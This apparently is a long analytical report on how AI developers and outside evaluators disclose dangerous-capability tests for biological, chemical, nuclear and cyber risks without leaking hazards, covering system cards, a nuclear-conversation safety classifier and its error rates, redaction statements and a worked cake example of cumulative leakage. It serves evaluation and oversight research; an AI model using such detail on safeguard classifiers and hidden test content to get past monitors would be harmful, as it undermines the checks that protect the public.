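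Export controls can also prevent outsiders from rerunning an evaluation by cutting off access to the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that an emergency US directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut both models down worldwide, so outsiders couldn't run even a public test on them while they were offline.

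### Biology, where evaluators draw their own lines

Scientists publish most biological knowledge openly, including much of what they know about dangerous pathogens, so an evaluator can't look up which facts are secret. To judge whether a passage is safe to publish, SecureBio compares it with the dangerous prompts in its BioTIER benchmark or consults outside experts. The Frontier Model Forum sorts information into tiers. Developers can also publish nothing.

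Several AI developers published details of their chemical and biological evaluations in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared seven developers' reports that year. Anthropic described more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and included scores for people and other models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave a moderate amount of detail. Meta said it had tested for these risks but published no results, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu reported no such tests.

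Reed and colleagues found that even the fuller reports, by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, included no example questions. One of Anthropic's private tests had 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether these required the model to recall facts or plan a project. With so few questions, a score near 50% would also have a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

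Readers can fill some gaps themselves when a test is public. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its other models, so Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favors the model.

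Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examined eight developers and found that publicly described benchmarks were the most common type of biological evaluation. Models had rapidly reached the top of the scale on all of these benchmarks, so their scores, though the easiest for outsiders to check, may be the least useful for comparing models.

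#### The Mythos 5.1 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, shows how much a developer can now publish without releasing its test items. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2.

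The card gives a standard for each of the automated tests related to CB-1.

| Test | Result | Standard for concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | Expert average of 0.221 |
| DNA design test | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All five criteria for all 10 pathogens |

Readers can compare each score with its standard and see how much a test's software affects the results. Anthropic had updated the way it runs the virology test, and it reports two earlier models' scores under both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59, so the update reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and readers who see both sets of scores can understand why.

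Anthropic also explains why it plans to stop reporting the DNA design test. It doubts that the scores reliably predict whether the designs would work, and the automatic grading may reject valid approaches and pass useless ones. With this explanation, readers can discount the result without seeing the designs.

The card similarly describes the model's mistakes by type. Expert testers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, figures the model had guessed, and overconfident plans. Anthropic leaves out the correct values, which would have let an attacker repair the plans.

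Anthropic could describe the task itself for one exercise because it was defensive. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a fictional engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the plant disease teams on every measure.

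This is useful evidence that a model can make up for missing expertise, and outsiders can judge whether the task was realistic. But five teams is a very small sample. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but all five teams had its help, so that opinion was not tested. The result applies to weapons only if planning a defence requires much the same skills as planning an attack.

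Outsiders have already used the card to criticize Anthropic's methods. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but questions a test on modelling and designing RNA sequences. People were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the test, while the model got two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and a million tokens, which would cost about $50. The review values a human expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, so each person's work was worth $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, though the review's own estimate is 2 to 10 times. On either estimate, the model might have scored higher with a larger budget. Publishing these limits gave attackers nothing useful and allowed critics to suggest a specific improvement.

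A rerun is much harder because several of the scores come from an earlier version of the model that lacks the usual safeguards and that the public can't use. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had outsiders examine other risks. It suggests that a third party could read the non-public data, ask questions and publish its conclusions, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

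#### Where experts disagree

Specialists who want partial disclosure disagree about which parts to hide. The Frontier Model Forum would hide details such as the name of the virus in a published example question. Ackerman and colleagues name dangerous bacteria in their benchmark but leave out the answers.

The Forum would share the detailed methods of controlled studies only within trusted networks or keep them private, whereas Hong and colleagues published the design of their laboratory trial. Publishing a design is easier to defend for a trial with harmless materials than it would be for a study of a specific weapon.

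The Forum also generally reserves detailed interpretation of results for trusted networks, and it would withhold most details of the gravest threats even from them. Anthropic publishes the full scale its experts use to rate the model and lists the weaknesses behind its CB-2 decision. Publishing both seems reasonable, because the scale shows readers what a rating means and a weakness such as "poor strategic judgment" tells an attacker little that is useful.

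Developers could settle some of these disputes more easily if they gave a reason for each omission. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the public version leaves out company secrets, unfinished analyses and information that could help attackers, but only the last is omitted for safety. If each cut had a short label, such as "commercial" or "hazardous", critics could see which omissions they could reasonably challenge.

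### Chemistry, where the names are public

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lists certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three public schedules. The US government's page *Export Administration Regulations* lists changes that officials made to the export rules to carry out the treaty, including changes to the general prohibitions and the list of controlled goods. Laboratories need to know which substances the rules cover, so universities such as RPI publish lists of their names and registry numbers.

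An evaluator can often name a chemical listed in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention without telling an attacker anything new. The hazard is mainly in the answer to the evaluation question, which might explain how to make the chemical or get around a shortage of ingredients. A question about an unlisted chemical may be more sensitive, because the name alone could suggest a new weapon. The convention also covers unlisted chemicals if someone intends to use them as weapons, but an evaluator can't use the schedules to identify them.

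Developers publish much less about chemistry than about biology, despite the public lists. Even WMDP has less than a third as many questions on chemistry as on biology. OpenAI gave its o3 model a single rating for biological and chemical risk, but all the tests that the Future of Life Institute lists for that rating are biological. Judging by its table of contents, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has about one page on chemical risk and about nine on biological evaluations.

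The Mythos 5.1 card has the same imbalance, since all its automated tests for weapons risk are biological. It also reports an organic chemistry benchmark among the model's scientific abilities, but the benchmark measures general skill and has no threshold for danger.

The chemical evidence comes mainly from three experts who tried to develop attack scenarios with the model's help. They rated its usefulness from 0 (no more help than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), and the third rated it 0.

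If the first two experts both gave a 3 and the third gave a 0, the median is 3 and the average is 2, so whether the model looks like a specialist depends on which summary is reported. Three ratings are also too few to show how common the third expert's view is. The 95% interval for the share of experts who would give a 0 runs from about 1% to 91%.

Readers can't tell why the experts disagreed. The third expert may have chosen a harder scenario, written worse prompts or noticed errors that the others missed. Anthropic could ask each expert to rate the other two transcripts as well, then publish all nine ratings without disclosing any chemistry. If all three gave the third expert's transcript a 0 and the others a 3, the difference would come from the sessions rather than the judges. Recruiting ten more chemists would help even more.

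A government with its own chemists can give readers more evidence. The UK institute's 2024 results covered chemistry as well as biology, so readers had more than three opinions to rely on.

### Nuclear tests that the developer may not see

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the special materials they need, and using those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to mark the information as secret, so people often call it "born secret".

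On a literal reading of the rule, a private evaluator could create Restricted Data by writing a good weapons question with a correct answer, and so could an AI model that worked out the answer. The courts have never fully settled whether the government can enforce the rule against someone who used only public sources. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had relied on unclassified material. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

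The people who can best judge an answer about weapon design work for the government or its laboratories, and they can't discuss it with a company whose staff lack clearance. The developer may therefore know that officials tested its model but not see the questions or the detailed results.

#### Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration

In the best-documented example, Anthropic began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company didn't disclose the findings but planned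 to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that came out of this work. It sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmful and harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic was already running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two sides built it without exchanging secrets.

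1. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could lawfully show to Anthropic's staff.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. This meant it didn't have to share users' conversations.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly.
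5. Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the test.

Anthropic published an account of this process and three figures. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic didn't publish the warning signs, the prompts or what the NNSA had learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge.

Readers can use the figures to work out what share of the prompts in Anthropic's test were harmful. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the total at more than 300. If it was exactly 300, about 81 were harmless.

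The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 harmless examples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. At that rate, if one in 100 real conversations about nuclear topics were harmful, the classifier would raise almost four false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught. Anthropic did find false alarms in real use, when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

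The NNSA's review is stronger evidence than a developer's own claim, because Anthropic couldn't choose labels that suited its classifier. But the warning signs and the example prompts both came from the NNSA, so the test would probably have missed any danger the agency had overlooked.

More importantly, the figures measure how well a safeguard works, not whether Claude could help someone design a weapon. A nearly perfect classifier would be reassuring about the public product even if the underlying model could provide detailed help with weapons, but it wouldn't stop someone from misusing a stolen copy of the weights.

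There is little other public evidence on models' nuclear ability. The Mythos 5.1 card has no section on nuclear risk. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned expert assessments of radiological and nuclear risks, but the three public benchmarks that the Future of Life Institute lists for the model cover only biology and chemistry.

Testing of this kind also depends on good relations between a company and a government. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that in March 2026 the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. A company that lost a government partner could build its own chemistry test, but it would struggle to replace the NNSA because it couldn't lawfully get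 the same information elsewhere.

### The four fields compared

The table summarizes typical US practice. Individual tests can differ, and a public biology benchmark such as WMDP allows many more checks than the private tests in the table.

| Field | Source of the restriction | Usual form of publication | Checks that survive | Main leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Disclosure customs; some classified government tests | Open tests and scores; details of flaws after a patch | Recalculation, rerun and validity check on open tests; part of the integrity check | Clues to unpatched flaws |
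| Biology | Mostly the evaluator's judgment; export rules for some technology | Scores, thresholds and general methods without the items | Recalculation; part of the validity check; reruns by approved borrowers | Which topics and steps experts consider important |
| Chemistry | Treaty schedules and export rules; the evaluator's judgment | A few expert ratings and a short summary | Recalculation; a small part of the validity check | Production methods, if items or answers get out |
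| Nuclear | Atomic Energy Act and classification | The fact that testing took place; scores for safeguards | Recalculation of the safeguard scores | Warning signs that show what officials look for |

Disclosure about cyber evaluations may become more like disclosure about biological, chemical and nuclear ones. A June 2026 executive order directed US security agencies to build a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to trusted partners. In contrast, OpenAI's public system card for GPT-6 Astra states that the model reached the company's own "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

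The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the government's standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared reviewers of this kind could also assess nuclear tests.

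## Using several techniques in one report

Most published evaluations combine several of these techniques. For example, OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats published scores, a general description of its method, and a partly redacted example. Readers, including attackers, often learn more from such a combination than from each part separately.

### How techniques support each other

The cake model's score of 12 out of 40 on the rescue questions means little to readers who have never seen one. If the developer adds an exemplar of typical difficulty and reports that nine of 20 pastry students answered it correctly, readers can tell that the questions are hard and that the model probably did worse than the students would have.

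A private test can show when a public proxy has stopped working. Among the eight models that took both the public jam questions and the private rescue questions, one that got 12 rescue questions right would typically get about 14 jam questions right. If a new model gets 12 rescue questions and 38 jam questions right, it may have trained on the jam questions, and its public score no longer indicates what it knows about caramel.

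A commitment makes an exemplar more trustworthy. If the developer publishes a hash of the test and then uses a public random number to pick the exemplar, readers know that the developer didn't choose an unusually easy question.

### How they leak together

Suppose the developer's draft contains three passages about the rescue questions, and each seems safe to print. A copyist starts with a list of 200 changes that might make the cake work.

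| Passage in the draft | What the copyist learns | Changes left, from this passage alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model got 36 right on ingredients, 30 on oven work and 12 on rescuing a collapsing layer." | The hard step concerns a layer | 50 |
| "Sample rescue question: After twenty minutes in the oven, [redacted]. What should the baker change?" | The trouble starts in the oven | 80 |
| "A rescue answer earned a point if it named the right piece of equipment." | The remedy is a piece of equipment | 40 |

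The breakdown hides which layer collapses, the redacted question hides the fault, and the grading rule hides the equipment. But if the clues are unrelated, the shares multiply:

200 × 1/4 × 2/5 × 1/5 = 4

The copyist now has only four changes to try, and one of them is using a metal tin. If some of the clues rule out the same changes, more than four will remain.

The developer doesn't have to remove all three passages. Removing the breakdown would leave 16 changes, removing the sample question would leave 10, and removing the grading rule would leave 20. The developer should reword the grading rule first, because readers would learn almost as much about the grading from "named the right remedy".

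It could also print the sample question without the topic it comes from. That would keep the copyist from connecting the question with the low score, but readers couldn't judge whether the question was relevant to the step that matters.

### Reviewing the whole report before release

A reviewer who approves passages one at a time will miss this kind of leak. The evaluator can review the finished draft as follows.

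1. *List the secrets.* Write down each fact that the report must not reveal, such as the metal tin.
2. *Collect the clues.* Include captions, topic labels, earlier reports and anything other evaluators have published about the same test.
3. *Do the arithmetic.* Try to recover each hidden figure by subtraction.
4. *Ask outsiders to guess.* Give the draft to bakers who have never seen the test, along with internet access and a capable AI model. Ask a second group to guess without the draft.
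5. *Cut and repeat.* Remove or blur the clue that reveals the most for the least benefit to readers, then try again with new people.
6. *Test the checks.* Ask an outsider which of the four checks they can still carry out.
7. *Write the redaction statement.* Then repeat the guessing, because the statement is also a clue.

The second group, which doesn't see the draft, matters because good bakers might think of a metal tin anyway. If two out of ten guess it without the draft and seven out of ten with it, the draft is probably giving it away. Ten people are too few to rule out a leak, though, because even if none of them guesses the secret, the true rate could be as high as about 26%. An AI model can easily make many more attempts. For a weapons test, the guessers should be vetted specialists, and the evaluator should keep their guesses confidential because a list of good guesses is hazardous.

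### Three 2025 reports graded under STREAM

Real reports have tended to leave out too much. Reed and colleagues graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the 28 criteria of the STREAM reporting standard. Two people separately assessed most of the chemical and biological benchmarks, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. For Gemini, one person made the first assessment. Reed and colleagues sent the companies the results for comment before finalizing the grades.

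All three graders had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant, but other graders might be more or less strict. The companies had also written their reports before STREAM came out.

| Report | Pages on these tests | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 4 | Open-ended protocol test | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | 4 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
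| Claude Opus 4 | 16 | Its highest-scoring tests | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | Its highest-scoring tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The page counts come from the Future of Life Institute, which rated Anthropic's level of detail as high and OpenAI's as moderate. The two companies look much closer under STREAM, which grades each test separately and gives no credit for describing more tests. If the missing grading details for the o3 protocol test count as three unmet criteria, that test also scores 11 out of 23.

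Reed and colleagues then took the best grade that any report had achieved on each criterion. A report with all of these grades would at least partly meet 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully. Most of the gap between 11 and 16 therefore consists of details that at least one developer had already published. For example, all three reports used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the expert scores that the other two included, and withholding either detail doesn't protect anyone from a weapon.

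No report met the other seven criteria, even partly. The most notable gaps were example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Hazard could explain the first two gaps, but it is a poor reason to omit the third item. OpenAI used thresholds internally, and Anthropic published one for each benchmark, but readers still needed to know how the results combined, such as whether a model that passes two of four thresholds is dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers register an indicative set of alarming results in advance, which they could later depart from if they explain why.

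Two reports from 2026 that this comparison didn't cover show some progress. In Anthropic's card, Mythos 5.1 exceeded three of the four standards for known weapons, and Anthropic treated it as having reached that risk level, although readers can't tell from those figures alone whether exceeding two would have been enough. The card also gives the time and computing limits for one test, in line with STREAM. Reflection AI's report on Beam gives the number of questions, the date of the virology test version and the number of runs, so others can see which results are comparable.

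Example questions remain the hardest gap to fill. Anthropic described the task in its crop-defence exercise, which gives readers something close to an example question, but the exercise would earn no credit under STREAM, which covers only benchmarks. These details also don't amount to a grade, which would require scoring every benchmark in both reports on up to 23 criteria.

### The redaction statement

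Readers need to know whether a report's conclusion depends on the missing material. Evaluators can explain this in a redaction statement, a short note on who removed the material, why, and how much it matters.

AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from a group of independent evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers how to handle sensitive information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and RAND among the Forum's founding members, and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and follows it by indicating whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

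"Materially affect" could mean that the conclusion depends on the hidden evidence or that the hidden evidence counts against it. If the cake developer hides the 12 rescue answers, the redaction is material in the first sense, even though readers who saw the number would agree with the developer's reassuring conclusion. A good statement makes clear which sense applies.

METR's statements about redactions show how much the wording matters. After its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the lack of a note doesn't show that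 nothing was removed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is clearer. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

Some evaluators want to narrow these rights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses evaluations in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. It recommends giving developers only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redaction only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would set a time limit on the process.

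A redaction statement is only as reliable as the person who judges what is material, so that person's conflicts of interest matter. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules because their employment question covers only evaluators who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. It misses people who recently left the developer or are discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman notes that the answer was "No" for METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, even though one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.

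### When the best evidence is missing

That assessment is a hard case for partial disclosure. It concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research, but it raised the same problem as assessments of weapons or cyberattack capabilities. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times).

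For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the Forum's letter would allow. The report explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential material could speed up its competitors.

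This reason could be about safety, commerce or both. A method that speeds up AI development is an information hazard if faster development is dangerous, and it is also valuable to the company that has it. Outsiders can't tell how much each concern contributed to a particular cut.

METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that the public argument is incomplete, but the missing evidence may not settle the question.

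METR published an unwelcome finding despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He also suggests that Congress should see the full version. Six weeks earlier, METR's Ajeya Cotra had argued more broadly, in a personal essay titled *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. METR's statement usefully makes clear where readers are relying on METR's judgment, but it can't replace the evidence.

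### A complete invented report

The cake developer could combine the techniques in a report of twelve sentences.

| Sentence | Check it supports |
| --- | --- |
| 1. "We tested whether our model could help an amateur with an ordinary kitchen copy the guild's cake." | Validity |
| 2. "On 1 March, before we trained the model, we published a hash of our 120 questions, answer key, grading rules and danger threshold, which is 30 correct answers out of 40 on Topic C." | Integrity |
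| 3. "In one run with one attempt per question, the model got 78 right: 36 of 40 on Topic A, 30 of 40 on Topic B and 12 of 40 on Topic C." | Recalculation |
| 4. "The 95% confidence interval for Topic C, allowing for the choice of questions, is 16% to 44%." | Recalculation |
| 5. "Chefs based the questions on failures in their own kitchens, and a second chef answered each one without seeing the key." | Validity |
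| 6. "Nine of 20 pastry students answered a typical Topic C question correctly, and nine also answered this new one: 'A baker's macarons crack on top, although the oven temperature is right. What should the baker do differently?'" | Validity, for difficulty only |
| 7. "Two people spent 80 hours improving the prompts, and the last 30 hours added no correct answers on Topic C." | Validity |
| 8. "The model, which is open to the public, got 118 right on our 200 public pastry questions with the prompt we have posted." | Rerun, for the public test only |
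| 9. "The baking institute matched our file to the hash, used a public random number to choose 20 Topic C questions, and found one wrong answer in the key." | Integrity and validity |
| 10. "We conclude that the model cannot yet coach an amateur through a copy of the cake." | None; this is the claim to check |
| 11. "We removed the hidden questions, their topic names and our prompts for them because they would help a copyist." | None; it explains the gap |
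| 12. "Our conclusion depends on this material, and the institute, which read the 20 questions and all the prompts, agrees with it." | Validity, through the institute |

Sentence 1 supports the validity check because readers can't judge whether a test measures the right ability until they know which ability the developer meant to measure. The AAIMES Network's guide similarly notes that an explicit purpose helps readers judge an evaluator's choice of design, metrics and data.

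The public test in sentence 8 originally contained only the 40 jam questions. During the review, a baker guessed from them that the cake's filling was the hard part, so the developer mixed them with 160 questions about other kinds of pastry. Outsiders can still rerun the whole set, but they no longer know which questions are the closest substitutes for the hidden ones.

Readers can use sentence 9 to estimate how much errors in the answer key might matter. The key had one wrong answer in a random sample of 20 of the topic's 40 questions, so it probably has no more than about seven across all 40. Even if the model lost a point to each of those seven errors, its corrected score would be 19, well below the threshold of 30.

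Readers can't judge whether Topic C covers the step that stops amateurs, because the developer has hidden the topic's name. They have to rely on the baking institute for that, and its opinion is more credible if sentence 12 also states how long its chefs spent on the material and who paid them.
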